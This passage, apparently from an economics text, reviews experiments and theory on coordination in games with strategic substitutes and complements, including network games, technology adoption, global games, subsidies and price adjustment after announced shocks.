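In all these experiments, the two partners gain most when both do more. On a network, the efficient outcome may instead require some people to act and others not to. Charness, Feri and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, ran yes-or-no games of both kinds with 580 participants in Innsbruck. The payoffs are simple:

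- With substitutes, a person gets 100 if they or at least one neighbour acts, and 0 otherwise. Acting costs 50.
- With complements, a person who stays inactive gets 50. A person who acts gets 33.33 for each neighbour who also acts.

The game of substitutes is a best-shot good. In the game of complements, acting pays only if at least two neighbours act.

The first experiment used three networks of five people, A to E. The first network was a line, A–B–C–D–E. The second added a link between B and D, so that B, C and D formed a triangle, with A linked to B and E linked to D. The third was the same as the second but without the link between C and D. In each of 40 rounds, a computer drew new groups of five, a new network and new positions. In the simplest version, everyone knew the network and their position in it.

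With substitutes, all three networks have several equilibria. In some, two people act and everyone benefits, for a total payoff of 500 − 100 = 400, the most the group can get. In others, three people act, for a total of 350. The participants settled on an equilibrium of the second kind, in which A, C and E act while B and D free ride. Individual choices matched this equilibrium 87.6 per cent of the time. All five people in a group matched it in 37 per cent of rounds in the first half and 68 per cent in the second.

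The group gives up 50 this way, but the outcome is easier to repair. If B and E are the two who act in the triangle network and B forgets, A, B and C all lose their benefit, and each has a reason to act. If A and C act before B does, the group ends up with three active people and stays there. If A, C and E are the ones acting and C forgets, only C loses anything and has a reason to change.

Leonardo Boncinelli and Paolo Pin proved a general version of this in 2012. If people in a best-shot network game make rare mistakes over a long period, the group spends nearly all its time in an equilibrium with the largest possible number of contributors. For the same reason, the nine outer givers in the street-lighting star were more secure than the single giver at the hub. B and D also have a selfish reason to prefer the outcome with three contributors, since neither of them contributes in it.

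With complements, the line and the third network have only one equilibrium, in which nobody acts, and 96 per cent of choices matched it. The triangle network has a second equilibrium, in which B, C and D all act and get 66.67 each instead of 50. Acting is risky because a player who acts gets only 33.33 if one of the other two stays out, and nothing if both do. It is worth the risk only if the player thinks each of the others is at least 75 per cent likely to act. B, C and D still acted 74 per cent of the time. Three of the four sets of participants reached the better equilibrium, while the fourth gradually stopped acting.

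Charness and colleagues call the active triangle the efficient equilibrium, and its total payoff is 300, compared with 250 in the other equilibrium. The total would rise to 333 if A and E acted as well, because they would each lose 16.67 but B and D would each gain 33.33. So with complements, the outcome with the highest total payoff is not an equilibrium in any of the three networks. With substitutes it is an equilibrium in all three, but the players chose a different equilibrium. Where the triangle held, complements still came slightly closer to the highest possible total, reaching 90 per cent of it compared with 87.5 per cent for substitutes.

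### When nobody is sure of the network

People often know how many contacts they have but not how their contacts are connected. Galeotti and colleagues analysed this case in the 2010 version of their *Network Games* and found that whether people act depends on a threshold number of links. People with few links act and those with many free ride when actions are substitutes, whereas well-connected people act when actions are complements, because enough of their neighbours are likely to be active. Uncertainty also removes many of the equilibria that exist when everyone knows the network.

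Charness and colleagues tested this by telling participants only how many links they had and how likely the triangle network was. With substitutes, there was a single equilibrium at each probability, and play came close to it:

| Chance of the triangle network | Acted with 1 link | Acted with 2 links | Acted with 3 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| 80% | 93% | 60% | 10% |

Uncertainty about the network reduces a group's payoff fairly little. In equilibrium, the average total payoff is 320 when the chance of the triangle is 20 per cent and 335 when it is 80 per cent, compared with the 350 that groups aimed for when they knew the network.

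Uncertainty about the network reduced coordination more under complements. With an 80 per cent chance of the triangle, there is still an equilibrium in which everyone with two or three links acts. But by the last ten rounds, only 4 per cent of people with two links and 15 per cent of those with three were acting, partly because acting had become less profitable. People with two links are more common in the line than in the triangle network, so a person with two links has only a two-thirds chance of being in the triangle. Even if everyone follows the better equilibrium, that person expects to gain 8.3 by acting, half the 16.7 available when the network is certain.

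When the triangle has a 95 per cent chance of occurring, that person's expected gain is 14.3, close to the gain under certainty. At first people acted about as often as they did under certainty, but activity then declined, and half the groups ended up inactive. Charness and colleagues conclude that uncertainty itself makes coordination harder, apart from its effect on expected payoffs. When the network is known, each member of the triangle also knows that the other two know it. But each version had only four independent sets of ten people, and one of the four failed even under certainty.

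Uncertainty reduced coordination much less in denser networks. When Charness and colleagues added a link to each five-person network, most people with two or three links kept acting, even when the best-connected new network had only a 20 per cent chance of being selected. In that network, four people can act together, and two of them have three active neighbours each. Those two still gain from acting if one neighbour drops out, whereas in the triangle a single dropout leaves both of the others worse off, much as one low effort does in a minimum-effort game.

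The same was true of groups of 20 people who knew the shape of the network but not their position in it. Activity fell steeply in two of three sessions with 20 links but held up in all six sessions with 27 links. In those six sessions, about nine in ten people with two links acted, as did nearly everyone with more.

### The results by test

| Test | Matched games, 30 rounds | Matched games, uncertain end | First five-person networks |
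|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the efficient outcome an equilibrium? | In neither game | In both games | With substitutes only |
| 2. Do players reach an equilibrium? | Many pairs do not | Not measured directly | Mostly, with both |
| 3. Do they reach the better outcome? | Complements ahead | Equal on average; substitutes ahead on full cooperation | Complements ahead if the network is known |
| 4. How fast? | Complements ahead | Not compared | Not compared |
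| 5. Does it survive mistakes? | Cooperation equally durable until the end | Few breakdowns to judge by | Substitutes ahead |

The second test needs careful interpretation in the two-person games, because pairs that settled at the equilibrium of a single round would be failing to cooperate. In the 30-round experiment, pairs did not converge on that equilibrium or any other common outcome, and differences between pairs were as large late in the game as early on.

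Only the 30-round experiment gives a clear result on speed, and that result is based on 11 successful pairs in each game. Experiments on adjustment after a shock, such as those of Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran, measure a different kind of speed because the equilibrium in their games is already efficient.

On the fifth test, lapses between two partners seem to do more damage with substitutes. When cooperation broke down in Mermer and colleagues' matches of uncertain length, the injured player typically went back to about 14 with complements but far below that with substitutes, though such cases were few. In the experiment of Embrey and colleagues, between 22 and 37 per cent of the programs with substitutes met a partner's selfish best response with the harshest action available, compared with 2 to 4 per cent with complements. With complements, a selfish partner still follows part of the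 way instead of backing off, which gives less offence and leaves the pair closer to its earlier level of cooperation.

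## When does technology adoption fail to coordinate, and what gets it moving?

All ten firms adopted the standard when they chose in turn, but only because each could see the earlier choices and knew what the others stood to gain. Without that knowledge, a group can stay with the old technology even though every member would prefer that they all switch, which is the coordination failure Cooper and John described.

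### Fear that the others will not move

The starkest evidence comes from minimum-effort games, in which a player's payoff depends on their own effort and on the lowest effort in the group. A supply chain that can't give up paper invoices until its last member goes digital is in roughly this position. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the first experiments of this kind and published them in 1990 as *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their players chose a number from 1 to 7, learned the lowest number anyone had chosen, and then played again. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, used the same game with every payoff 40 cents lower. In dollars, each of his players received

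0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice).

Each player gets 90 cents if everyone chooses 7 and 30 cents if everyone chooses 1. Nobody has a reason to free-ride when everyone chooses 7, because a player who drops to 6 alone loses 10 cents. But choosing 7 is risky because someone else may choose a lower number. Compared with choosing 1, it gains a player 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if any of them chooses 1. If the others choose only 7 or 1, then 7 is worth choosing when the chance that *all* of them choose 7 is at least one half. In a group of 15, each of the other 14 must then be about 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

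The table sets this required confidence beside the results that Weber collected from several studies:

| Group size | Confidence needed in each other player | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round 5 | Lowest choice was 1 in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 71% | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 87% | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 91% | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 92% | 2 | 0% | 100% |
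| 14–16 | 95% | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Van Huyck and colleagues ran the seven groups in the last row themselves. From the fourth round on, the lowest choice in every group was 1.

Weber suspected that large firms manage to coordinate by starting small. He began with pairs, which nearly always reached 7, and added people, almost always one at a time, until there were 12. In nine sessions, the newcomers had seen the group's results. Three of these groups were still at 7 when they reached 12 people, and two others held at 5 and 3. The remaining four fell to 1, three of them by the time the twelfth person joined. In three further sessions, the newcomers had not seen the results, and all three groups had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members. All five groups that started with 12 people also fell to 1. Slow growth therefore doesn't guarantee coordination, but the only large groups that succeeded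 in these experiments had grown slowly and added people who had seen the group's results.

### The better equilibrium and the safer one

A smaller example separates the two considerations that pull against each other here. Two firms each choose between an old standard, which works equally well with or without a partner, and a new one, which needs a partner. The entries are the payoffs to the firm making the choice:

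| | Other firm adopts the new | Other firm keeps the old |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt the new** | 4 | 0 |
| **Keep the old** | 3 | 3 |

Both firms adopting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, since each gets 4 instead of 3. But a firm that adopts gains 1 if the other does too and loses 3 if it doesn't, so it will adopt only if it thinks the other is at least 75 per cent likely to do the same. A firm that thinks the other is equally likely to adopt or not will keep the old standard, so the risk-dominant equilibrium is for both to keep it.

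In *Technology Adoption in Markets with Network Effects* (2012), Claudia Keser, Irina Suleymanova and Christian Wey tested whether people choose technologies for their higher payoff or their lower risk. They defined a technology's critical mass as the smallest share of users that makes it the best choice for everybody else, and showed that the technology with the lower critical mass is the risk-dominant one. In their experiment, both higher payoffs and lower risk made people favour a technology, so neither criterion alone explained their choices.

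Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2017), in *Adoption of a New Payment Method*, found a similar balance in a market with buyers and sellers. The new method costs less per transaction than cash, but sellers must pay a fixed fee to accept it. In equilibrium, either everybody uses it or nobody does, and universal use is better. Participants adopted it very quickly when the fee was low, but when the fee was high enough, sellers gradually learned to refuse it and most trade went back to cash.

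### How a little private doubt selects the cautious outcome

Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) gave a reason to expect the risk-dominant equilibrium even among perfectly rational players in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. Suppose each firm gets θ if both adopt the new standard, θ − 4 if it adopts alone, and 3 if it keeps the old standard. The table above shows the case θ = 4. If θ is below 3, a firm should keep the old standard whatever the other does, and if θ is above 7, it should adopt whatever the other does. If θ is between 3 and 7 and both firms know it exactly, there are two equilibria.

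Now suppose each firm has only its own estimate of θ, accurate to within 0.1, and no other information about which values are likely.

1. A firm with an estimate below 3 keeps the old standard.

2. A firm with an estimate of exactly 3 would break even if the other were certain to adopt. But the other's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher, and if it is lower, the other firm stays put. The chance that it adopts is therefore at most one half, and a firm that adopts on an estimate of 3 expects to lose at least 2. It keeps the old standard, and so does a firm with a slightly higher estimate.

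3. The cut-off can now move up. If every firm with an estimate below k keeps the old standard, a firm with an estimate of k expects to gain at most k − 5 by adopting. As long as k is below 5, this firm stays put too, and the cut-off rises again until it reaches 5.

4. The same reasoning works downwards from 7. If every firm with an estimate above k adopts, a firm at k expects to gain at least k − 5, so the cut-off falls until it reaches 5.

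In the only remaining outcome, each firm adopts if its estimate is above 5 and keeps the old standard if it is below 5. When θ is 4, both firms keep the old standard, although both know they would earn more by adopting together. A firm with an estimate of 4 knows that the other's is at least 3.8, but a firm with an estimate of 3.8 can't rule out that the other's is as low as 3.6, and a few more steps reach estimates at which a firm would never adopt. The result is the same however small the error in the estimates.

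Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin extended this reasoning to large groups, most famously to speculators deciding whether to attack a currency. In their version, a player at the cut-off thinks every possible number of other participants is equally likely. As before, a household on the river then expects to lose 2 by joining the messaging system, so nobody joins.

The game can again have several equilibria if the players also share public information that is precise enough compared with their private estimates. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the currency game in the laboratory in 2004 and found that most people did use cut-offs, but with common information they took the risky, more profitable action more often than the theory predicts. Real groups are probably somewhat less cautious than the two firms at θ = 4.

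The argument is much less useful for substitutes. Suppose two neighbours can each pay 3 for a metre of embankment, and that the first metre is worth θ to each of them and the second θ − 4. If θ is between 3 and 7, exactly one of them should pay. In one equilibrium, neighbour A pays whenever A's estimate of θ is above 3, and neighbour B pays only when B's is above 7. In another, the roles are reversed. Private errors in these estimates eliminate neither equilibrium. With the standard, very low values of θ led both firms towards one equilibrium and very high values led them towards the other. Here neither neighbour pays when θ is low and both pay when it is high, so the extremes don't help determine which one should pay in between.

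### Not knowing how much the others want to switch

Farrell and Saloner's 1985 article on standardisation, which contains the bandwagon argument, also shows how excess inertia arises when firms know only their own preferences. In a made-up example, each of two firms gets 1 if both use the same standard and 0 if they don't, plus v if it uses the new standard rather than the old. Each firm's v is equally likely to be anywhere from −3 to 1, and only that firm knows it. Each has two chances to switch to the new standard and can't switch back.

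If one firm leads by switching at the first chance, the other follows when its own v is at least −1, which is true half the time. A firm with v = 0.4 expects 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 if it leads. If it waits, it gets 1 when the other does nothing and 1.4 when the other leads, or about 1.04 on average, so it waits. In equilibrium, a firm leads only if its v is above 0.56. Two firms with v = 0.4 therefore both wait and get 1 each, although each would get 1.4 if both switched. Among pairs in which both firms would rather switch together, about 32 per cent do not switch.

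Letting the firms talk solves this problem when both favour the switch, because they can say so and then make it, but it can create another problem when they disagree. Suppose one firm has v = 0.6 and the other has −0.5. Without talk, the keen firm switches first and the reluctant one follows, for a total of 2.1. If the reluctant firm first announces that it is opposed, the keen firm sees only a one-third chance of being followed and doesn't switch, so the total falls to 2. Farrell and Saloner likewise found that communication removes excess inertia when firms want the same thing and can make it worse when they don't.

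In their 1986 article *Installed Base and Compatibility*, Farrell and Saloner studied users who arrive over time, when earlier users, the installed base, are already committed to the old technology. The first newcomers to choose the new technology have few others to use it with until more follow, so each may choose the old one even when a general switch would be worthwhile. Newcomers may also make the opposite mistake, switching when the group as a whole loses by it, because they ignore the effect on existing users, whose network stops growing. Farrell and Saloner call this excess momentum.

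In the laboratory, an installed base strongly influences which technology buyers choose. In *Experimental Evidence on Product Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (2003), buyers arrived in two stages. When one technology had built a strong network in the first stage, more than 80 per cent of second-stage buyers chose it, though it usually cost more. In some sessions, over three-quarters of first-stage buyers chose the more expensive technology because they expected second-stage buyers to choose it too.

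### The QWERTY dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known supposed case of lock-in, in which an installed base keeps people on an inferior technology. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) traced the layout to attempts in the 1870s to stop typebars from jamming. Once touch typing spread, typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. The layout therefore stayed in use even after better machines had fixed the jamming. David cited US Navy experiments with August Dvorak's rival layout, in which the extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

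Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was no good evidence for Dvorak's layout. They found the Navy's comparison badly controlled and thought that Dvorak, then a naval officer, had probably been involved in it. They preferred a 1956 government study, in which typists needed more than 25 days of training on the Dvorak layout to regain their old speed. These typists then improved less with further practice than typists who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also pointed out that QWERTY had beaten several rivals in its early years, and that any employer could have profited from retraining its own typists if retraining really paid for itself in ten days.

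That last argument seems to me the strongest on either side, because a large office with its own machines and staff can switch without the rest of the world. It applies less to a typist who expects to change jobs. David's account of why everyone kept learning the same layout is still convincing, but a coordination failure also requires a clearly better equilibrium that people failed to reach, and nobody has shown that everyone using Dvorak's layout would have been one.

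### Disagreement over which standard

Two firms may both want a common standard but favour different ones. Suppose each gets 5 if both adopt its favourite and 3 if both adopt the other's. If they adopt different standards, a firm gets 1 if it chose its own favourite and 0 if it chose the other's. Sharing either standard is an equilibrium, and neither is better for both firms. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm chooses at random, picking its own favourite with probability 5/7. They then fail to match 59 per cent of the time and average 2.14 each, less than the 3 either would get by sharing the other's favourite.

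Different ideas of fairness can also make coordination fail. Baranski, Reuben and Riedl (2025), in *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success*, asked people how a coordination game should be played before having them play it. Homogeneous groups shared one ideal, which could serve as a focal point, while mixed groups held several conflicting ones.

Firms can overcome a failure to coordinate by negotiating, but that takes time. In a 1988 model, Farrell and Saloner compared a standards committee with a market in which either firm can commit to a standard first and hope the other follows. The committee reaches a common standard more often but later, and on balance the firms do better with the committee.

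### Irrigation pumps in Andhra Pradesh

*Farmers' Adoption of Irrigation Technologies* (Müller, Rommel and Kimmich, 2016) studies a real technology with a tipping point. In the Indian villages it covers, 15 to 30 electric pumps typically share a transformer, and poor power quality burns out the motors. Capacitors, which cost about 200 rupees ($4) each, improve the power for everyone on the transformer, but one alone has almost no effect.

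The researchers had 225 farmers play 12 rounds of a game based on this problem, in fixed groups of five or ten. In the less generous version, a farmer in a group of five earned these amounts in rupees:

| Other farmers who buy a capacitor | 0–1 | 2–3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys | −10 | 4 | 5 |
| Does not buy | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Gain from buying | −10 | +2 | −1 |

Each farmer's gain from buying rises and then falls as more of the others buy, so the farmers' choices are complements while the gain is rising and substitutes once it is falling. In equilibrium, either nobody buys or exactly four of the five do, though the group earns most if all five buy.

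At least one farmer bought in every round. Farmers bought in 65 per cent of cases, and only 21 of 360 rounds had too few buyers to improve the power. Their difficulty was settling who could go without buying. Groups of five reached an equilibrium with four buyers in 37 per cent of rounds, and groups of ten reached the corresponding equilibrium, with eight buyers, in 18 per cent.

In half the rounds, one randomly chosen, anonymous farmer led by deciding first, and the others heard the decision before choosing. In the first round, 63 per cent of farmers bought when there was a leader and 72 per cent when there wasn't, though the difference was only marginally significant. Having a leader did not affect how often groups reached equilibrium. Higher payoffs had no clear effect in the first round but raised buying over the whole game.

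Outside the game, about 80 per cent of the farmers had heard of capacitors, but only about one in ten pump owners had installed one. Müller and colleagues suggest that decisions in the field are more complex than in the game. The game also removed much of the uncertainty that could hold farmers back, because the organisers explained the threshold and announced the number of buyers after every round.

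### Paying people to move

If fear keeps a group at the worse equilibrium, a subsidy might change what people expect of one another. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested this with "firms" of four people playing a minimum-effort game. Each chose an effort E of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 and earned

200 − 5E + B × (lowest effort in the firm),

where B is a bonus rate. For the first ten rounds B was 6. A person who raised effort from 0 to 10 then lost 50 for certain and got back 60 only if all three others did the same, so each of them had to be 94 per cent likely to do it. The lowest effort was zero in 71 per cent of cases.

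Raising the bonus, B, to 14 lowers the required confidence to about 71 per cent (the working paper gives 76, but its payoffs imply the lower figure). Effort rose, but it rose just as much when B increased only to 8 or 10, and it mostly stayed up when B was later reduced. Stopping and restarting the game without a higher bonus had no such effect. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase works mainly as a signal for everyone to move at the same time. A delay of ten rounds weakened the effect but did not remove it.

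A government that wants to bring about adoption also has to decide whom to pay. On the river, if households join the messaging system one by one, the first seven lose a total of 24.5 and the last three gain a total of 4.5. A divide-and-conquer subsidy pays the first household enough to join even if nobody else does, the second enough to join if the first has, and so on. This costs 24.5, or 20 if the government can charge the last three households for their gains. The government can instead pay each of the ten households 2, also 20 in total, which is just enough to make joining as safe as staying out. The two totals of 20 match because the first scheme offsets each household's own loss or gain, while the second pays every household the average net loss.

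In theory, divide and conquer is more reliable. With payments slightly above these amounts, everyone joining is the only equilibrium, whereas with equal payments nobody joining is also an equilibrium. But when Heijmans and Suetens (2025) compared equally expensive schemes of the two kinds in the laboratory, in *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, they found that subsidies making the efficient equilibrium risk-dominant produced more coordination, or the same for less money. One possible reason is that under divide and conquer the later households must trust that all the earlier ones have understood their offers, while an equal subsidy directly improves each household's own odds.

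Global games, in which players are uncertain about payoffs, also give some theoretical support for equal subsidies. In *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (Heijmans 2023), the subsidies that make the desired outcome the only equilibrium are the same for identical players. Under these subsidies, whether adoption is a player's best choice still depends on what others do. Heijmans warns that an overly aggressive subsidy could itself cause coordination failure.

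A guarantee can be cheaper still. Suppose the government promises to make up the loss of 3 for either of the two firms in the earlier table if it adopts alone. Adopting then pays 4 if the other firm adopts and 3 if it doesn't, while keeping the old standard pays 3. A firm can't lose by adopting, and if both adopt, the government pays nothing. In *The Global Climate Game*, Heijmans (2022) designs a subsidy for technologies with network effects that also costs nothing in equilibrium. The promise has to be credible, and the government could face a large bill if adoption stalled.

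### Choosing whom to start with

When potential adopters differ, who adopts first can matter as much as how many do. Ryan and Tucker (2012), in *Heterogeneity and the Dynamics of Technology Adoption*, studied how employees of a multinational firm took up video calling. The employees differed considerably in their adoption costs and in what they gained from the network. In simulations based on these estimates, giving the technology first to the right type of employee produced a larger and faster-growing network than spreading it around.

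Lori Beaman, Ariel BenYishay, Jeremy Magruder and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak tested such seeding in 200 villages in Malawi (*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, 2021). In each village, two farmers learned a new planting method to pass on to others. If one knowledgeable acquaintance is enough to persuade a farmer, the two should be far apart in the social network so that they reach as many people as possible. If a farmer needs to hear from two, they should have many acquaintances in common, because otherwise almost nobody hears from both. The evidence suggested that most farmers needed to learn from more than one person before adopting. Choosing the pair on that basis could increase adoption more than letting the local agricultural adviser choose. A farmer's own harvest didn't depend on whether the neighbours used the method, so the threshold here was in learning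 about it. That kind of threshold creates the same need to concentrate the first adopters.

### Why a temporary push can last

Suppose the government pays every household on the river 7 to join the messaging system for one year. Joining is now worthwhile even for a household that expects to be alone, so all ten join. When the payment ends, each household still gains 2.5 by staying because the other nine are on the system. The effect lasts because the payment moved the group past the tipping point to a second equilibrium. A shock such as India's cash shortage of 2016 can push people towards a new technology in the same way. If the group has only one equilibrium, however, the effect of a temporary push fades even when actions are complements.

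Suppose the government instead pays 4.5 of the 5 that a metre of embankment costs, and households have to renew their payments every year. A metre then costs a household only 0.5, so households build the efficient four metres, since even the fourth is worth 1 to the household that pays for it. When the subsidy ends, a metre costs a household 5 again. Any payer would now save 5 by stopping and lose a metre worth 1, so one of them stops. Another then stops, because it saves 5 and loses a metre worth 3, and the embankment is back at two metres.

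Subsidising only a few households, which can set off wider adoption of a messaging system, is even less useful here. If the government pays two new households to build a metre each, the two that were paying before can stop. When the subsidy ends, the new pair may well keep paying, since stopping would save each of them 5 but lose them a metre worth 6. If they do, the subsidy's only lasting effect is to change who pays.

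## Which kind of game settles faster after a change?

Getting a messaging system started means moving a group from one equilibrium to a better one. Often a change just moves the group's only equilibrium, as when costs fall or a central bank cuts the money supply. The players then need to reach the new equilibrium but don't have to choose between several. On this version of the fourth test, speed, most of the evidence suggests that games with strategic substitutes settle faster.

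### Copying mistakes and offsetting them

Suppose each player's best response depends on the group's average choice. In this invented example, the best response is 50 + 0.5 × the average with complements and 150 − 0.5 × the average with substitutes, so the equilibrium is 100 in both games. Then a change that everybody hears about halves the first number in each formula, to 25 and 75, and both equilibria fall to 50.

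If all the players predicted one another correctly, they would choose 50 immediately. Suppose instead that half are naive and still expect an average of 100. The other half are sophisticated: they know about the naive players and predict the true average, m.

With complements, the naive players choose 25 + 50 = 75 and the sophisticated ones choose 25 + 0.5m. The average of these two choices must itself be m:

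m = ½ × 75 + ½ × (25 + 0.5m), so m = 66.7.

With substitutes, the naive players choose 75 − 50 = 25 and the sophisticated ones choose 75 − 0.5m:

m = ½ × 25 + ½ × (75 − 0.5m), so m = 40.

| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Naive players choose | 75 | 25 |
| Sophisticated players choose | 58.3 | 55 |
| Average | 66.7 | 40 |
| Distance from the new equilibrium | 16.7 | 10 |

A group of naive players would miss by 25 in either game. If half the players were sophisticated and chose 50, the miss would be 12.5. The miss is larger than that with complements, because a sophisticated player earns more by staying close to the naive ones, and smaller with substitutes, because a sophisticated player earns more by deviating from 50 in the opposite direction. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, concluded that naive people generally have a disproportionate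 effect on the outcome when actions are complements. They began working on the question in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985).

The gap between the two games grows with the strength of the interaction. Suppose naive players always expect the last round's average to continue. With slopes of 0.5 and −0.5, the average comes within 1 of the new equilibrium in four rounds with complements and three with substitutes. With slopes of 0.9 and −0.9, it takes 20 rounds with complements and four with substitutes. If everyone is naive, both games take 38 rounds at those slopes, so substitutes settle faster only when some players think ahead.

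One such person can be enough to stop the swings in street-lighting gifts between 20 and 0, which went on forever because all ten neighbours were naive. If one neighbour predicts the others correctly, the other nine still overshoot in the first round by giving 2 each. From the second round on, the sophisticated neighbour gives 2 and the rest give nothing, so the total stays at its equilibrium level of 2.

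### Prices after an announced shock

*Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (Fehr and Tyran, 2008) tested the prediction with a pricing game. The 2007 working paper describes 76 students in Zurich who played in fixed groups of four, ten groups with complements and nine with substitutes. Each student chose a price from 1 to 30 in each of 30 rounds. After round 15, the experimenters halved the money supply, handed out new payoff tables and gave everyone time to study them. The change lowered the equilibrium average price from 25 to 12.5.

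Outside a narrow band around the equilibrium, a student's best response rose one for one with the others' average price in one game and fell one for one in the other. In both games, students earned the same amount in equilibrium and lost the same amount for a forecasting error of a given size. The equilibrium was also the best outcome for the group, so students could not gain by jointly keeping prices high.

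The groups' average prices differed from the new equilibrium by these amounts:

| Round after the shock | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.6 | −1.2 |
| 2 | +5.2 | +0.2 |
| 3 | +4.3 | 0.0 |
| 5 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| 8 | +1.5 | +0.1 |
| 12 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Prices stayed significantly above the equilibrium for eight rounds with complements but never differed significantly from it with substitutes. In the first two rounds, 67 per cent of the choices with substitutes were exactly right, compared with 23 per cent with complements.

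The students also stated what average price they expected from the others. In the first round after the shock, these expectations were 8.0 too high with complements and 0.9 too high with substitutes. More than 80 per cent of the choices after the shock were exact best responses to these expectations, so the students with complements knew how to respond but expected the others to adjust slowly.

Part of the slowness came from money illusion, the habit of treating amounts of money as if they were purchasing power. The payoff tables were in money, so students had to divide by the others' average price to find what a payoff was worth in real terms. When Fehr and Tyran gave other groups tables in real terms, the significant deviations with complements lasted four rounds instead of eight. With substitutes, prices adjusted at once whichever tables the students had.

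Haltiwanger and Waldman's mechanism explains some of the gap. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) reports a simulation in which three naive players and one sophisticated player take 11 rounds to reach equilibrium with complements and two with substitutes. But no single mix of players fits the experimental results for both games. The prices with substitutes resemble those of groups with one naive member in four, while the prices with complements, after the first round, resemble those of entirely naive groups.

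Fehr and Tyran conclude that substitutes also make people less naive, because sticking to an old expectation leads to a much bigger error. In the worked example, if everybody expects 100, the average is 75 with complements and 25 with substitutes, so the forecasts are off by 25 and 75 respectively. In the experiment's own games, if all four players had expected the old price to continue, they would have been wrong by about 2 with complements, which is easy to overlook, and by 22 to 24 with substitutes.

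### How much the payoff tables matter

Students looking for a number in a large table may settle on one that stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment on Nominal Price Inertia* (2018), a preprint, argues that focal points influenced the earlier results. Changing them in new experiments reduced the gap in initial price adjustment between complements and substitutes by 59 per cent. The preprint attributes the rest of the gap to participants seeing fewer strategies as viable when actions are substitutes.

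This is a serious objection to the size of Fehr and Tyran's gap, at least in the first round. It is less damaging to its direction, since about two-fifths of the initial gap remains and other researchers have found the same pattern with different tables. *Price Stickiness and Strategic Uncertainty* (Funaki, Kawamura and colleagues, 2023) removed several other possible causes of slow adjustment, though it was not designed to answer this objection. In the experiment, 270 students in Tokyo played in groups of five. All payoffs were in real terms, everyone in a group had the same table, and grey shading marked the best response to every possible average.

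The equilibrium price moved between 15 and 7, and the students knew in advance when it would change. Near equilibrium, the slopes were about 0.5 with complements and −0.5 with substitutes, as in the worked example. After the equilibrium first fell, the price with complements was 3.1 too high in the first round and still 0.7 too high in the thirteenth. With substitutes, it was 1.1 too high in the first round and 0.2 too high by the third.

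But when the price had to rise, the game with complements settled almost as fast. The average price was 1.2 too low in the first round and 0.2 too low by the third. Prices rose more readily than they fell because moving ahead of the others was much riskier when they had to fall. If the rest of the group still averaged 12 after a fall in costs, a student who went straight to the new equilibrium price of 7 lost 10 points, while one who stayed at 15 gained 2.2.

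Caution was therefore sensible for students with complements, who in the first round after a fall earned about 5.5 points more on average than they would have by going straight to 7. The equilibrium payoff was 5 points. To check this explanation, Funaki and colleagues gave another 60 students tables with the same best responses but equal losses for pricing too high and too low. The slow adjustment almost disappeared, with significant deviations for only three rounds in either direction.

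Complementarity was thus necessary for the long delay but not sufficient. Funaki and colleagues note that Fehr and Tyran's money tables were similarly lopsided, and Fehr and Tyran studied only a fall in prices, so their eight rounds are probably near the slow end of the range for games with complements.

### Agreeing on a forecast and getting it right

In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009), Heemeijer, Hommes, Sonnemans and Tuinstra asked people only to forecast. According to their 2004 report on the experiment, 78 people in Amsterdam formed 13 markets of six. In each of 50 periods they predicted the next price, and they earned more the closer they came. The price depended on the average of the six forecasts, plus a small random shock:

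- negative feedback: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)
- positive feedback: price = (20/21) × (3 + average forecast)

Markets for farm products typically have negative feedback, because growers who expect a high price produce more, which lowers the price. Markets for financial assets typically have positive feedback, because traders who expect a high price buy, which raises it. Forecasters want their forecasts to be close to the actual price, so forecasts are substitutes in the first market and complements in the second. The equilibrium price is 60 in both markets.

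In the six markets with negative feedback, prices and forecasts fluctuated for a few periods and then stayed close to 60, in most cases from well before the tenth period. In the seven markets with positive feedback, participants' forecasts came to agree with each other faster, usually after a single period, but on the wrong price. Prices drifted slowly above and below 60, and in some markets it was unclear whether they would ever settle there.

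With positive feedback, people didn't correct their forecasts because the price stayed close to them, even away from the equilibrium. If all six forecast 50, the price is 50.5, so they earn nearly the full reward although their forecasts are 10 below the equilibrium. With negative feedback, the same forecasts produce a price of 69.5, and everyone can see that something is wrong. Heemeijer and colleagues found that earnings were close to the maximum in almost every group under both kinds of feedback.

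Complements did better here if "coordinate" means that people come to expect the same thing, but substitutes did better if it means that they reach equilibrium. If everyone had always forecast the last price, both markets would have approached equilibrium at the same rate, with the distance from 60 halving about every 14 periods. But with substitutes, where feedback is negative, that rule produces prices alternately above and below 60, so a forecaster who averages two consecutive prices is already close to 60. With complements, recent prices are all on the same side of 60, and so is their average.

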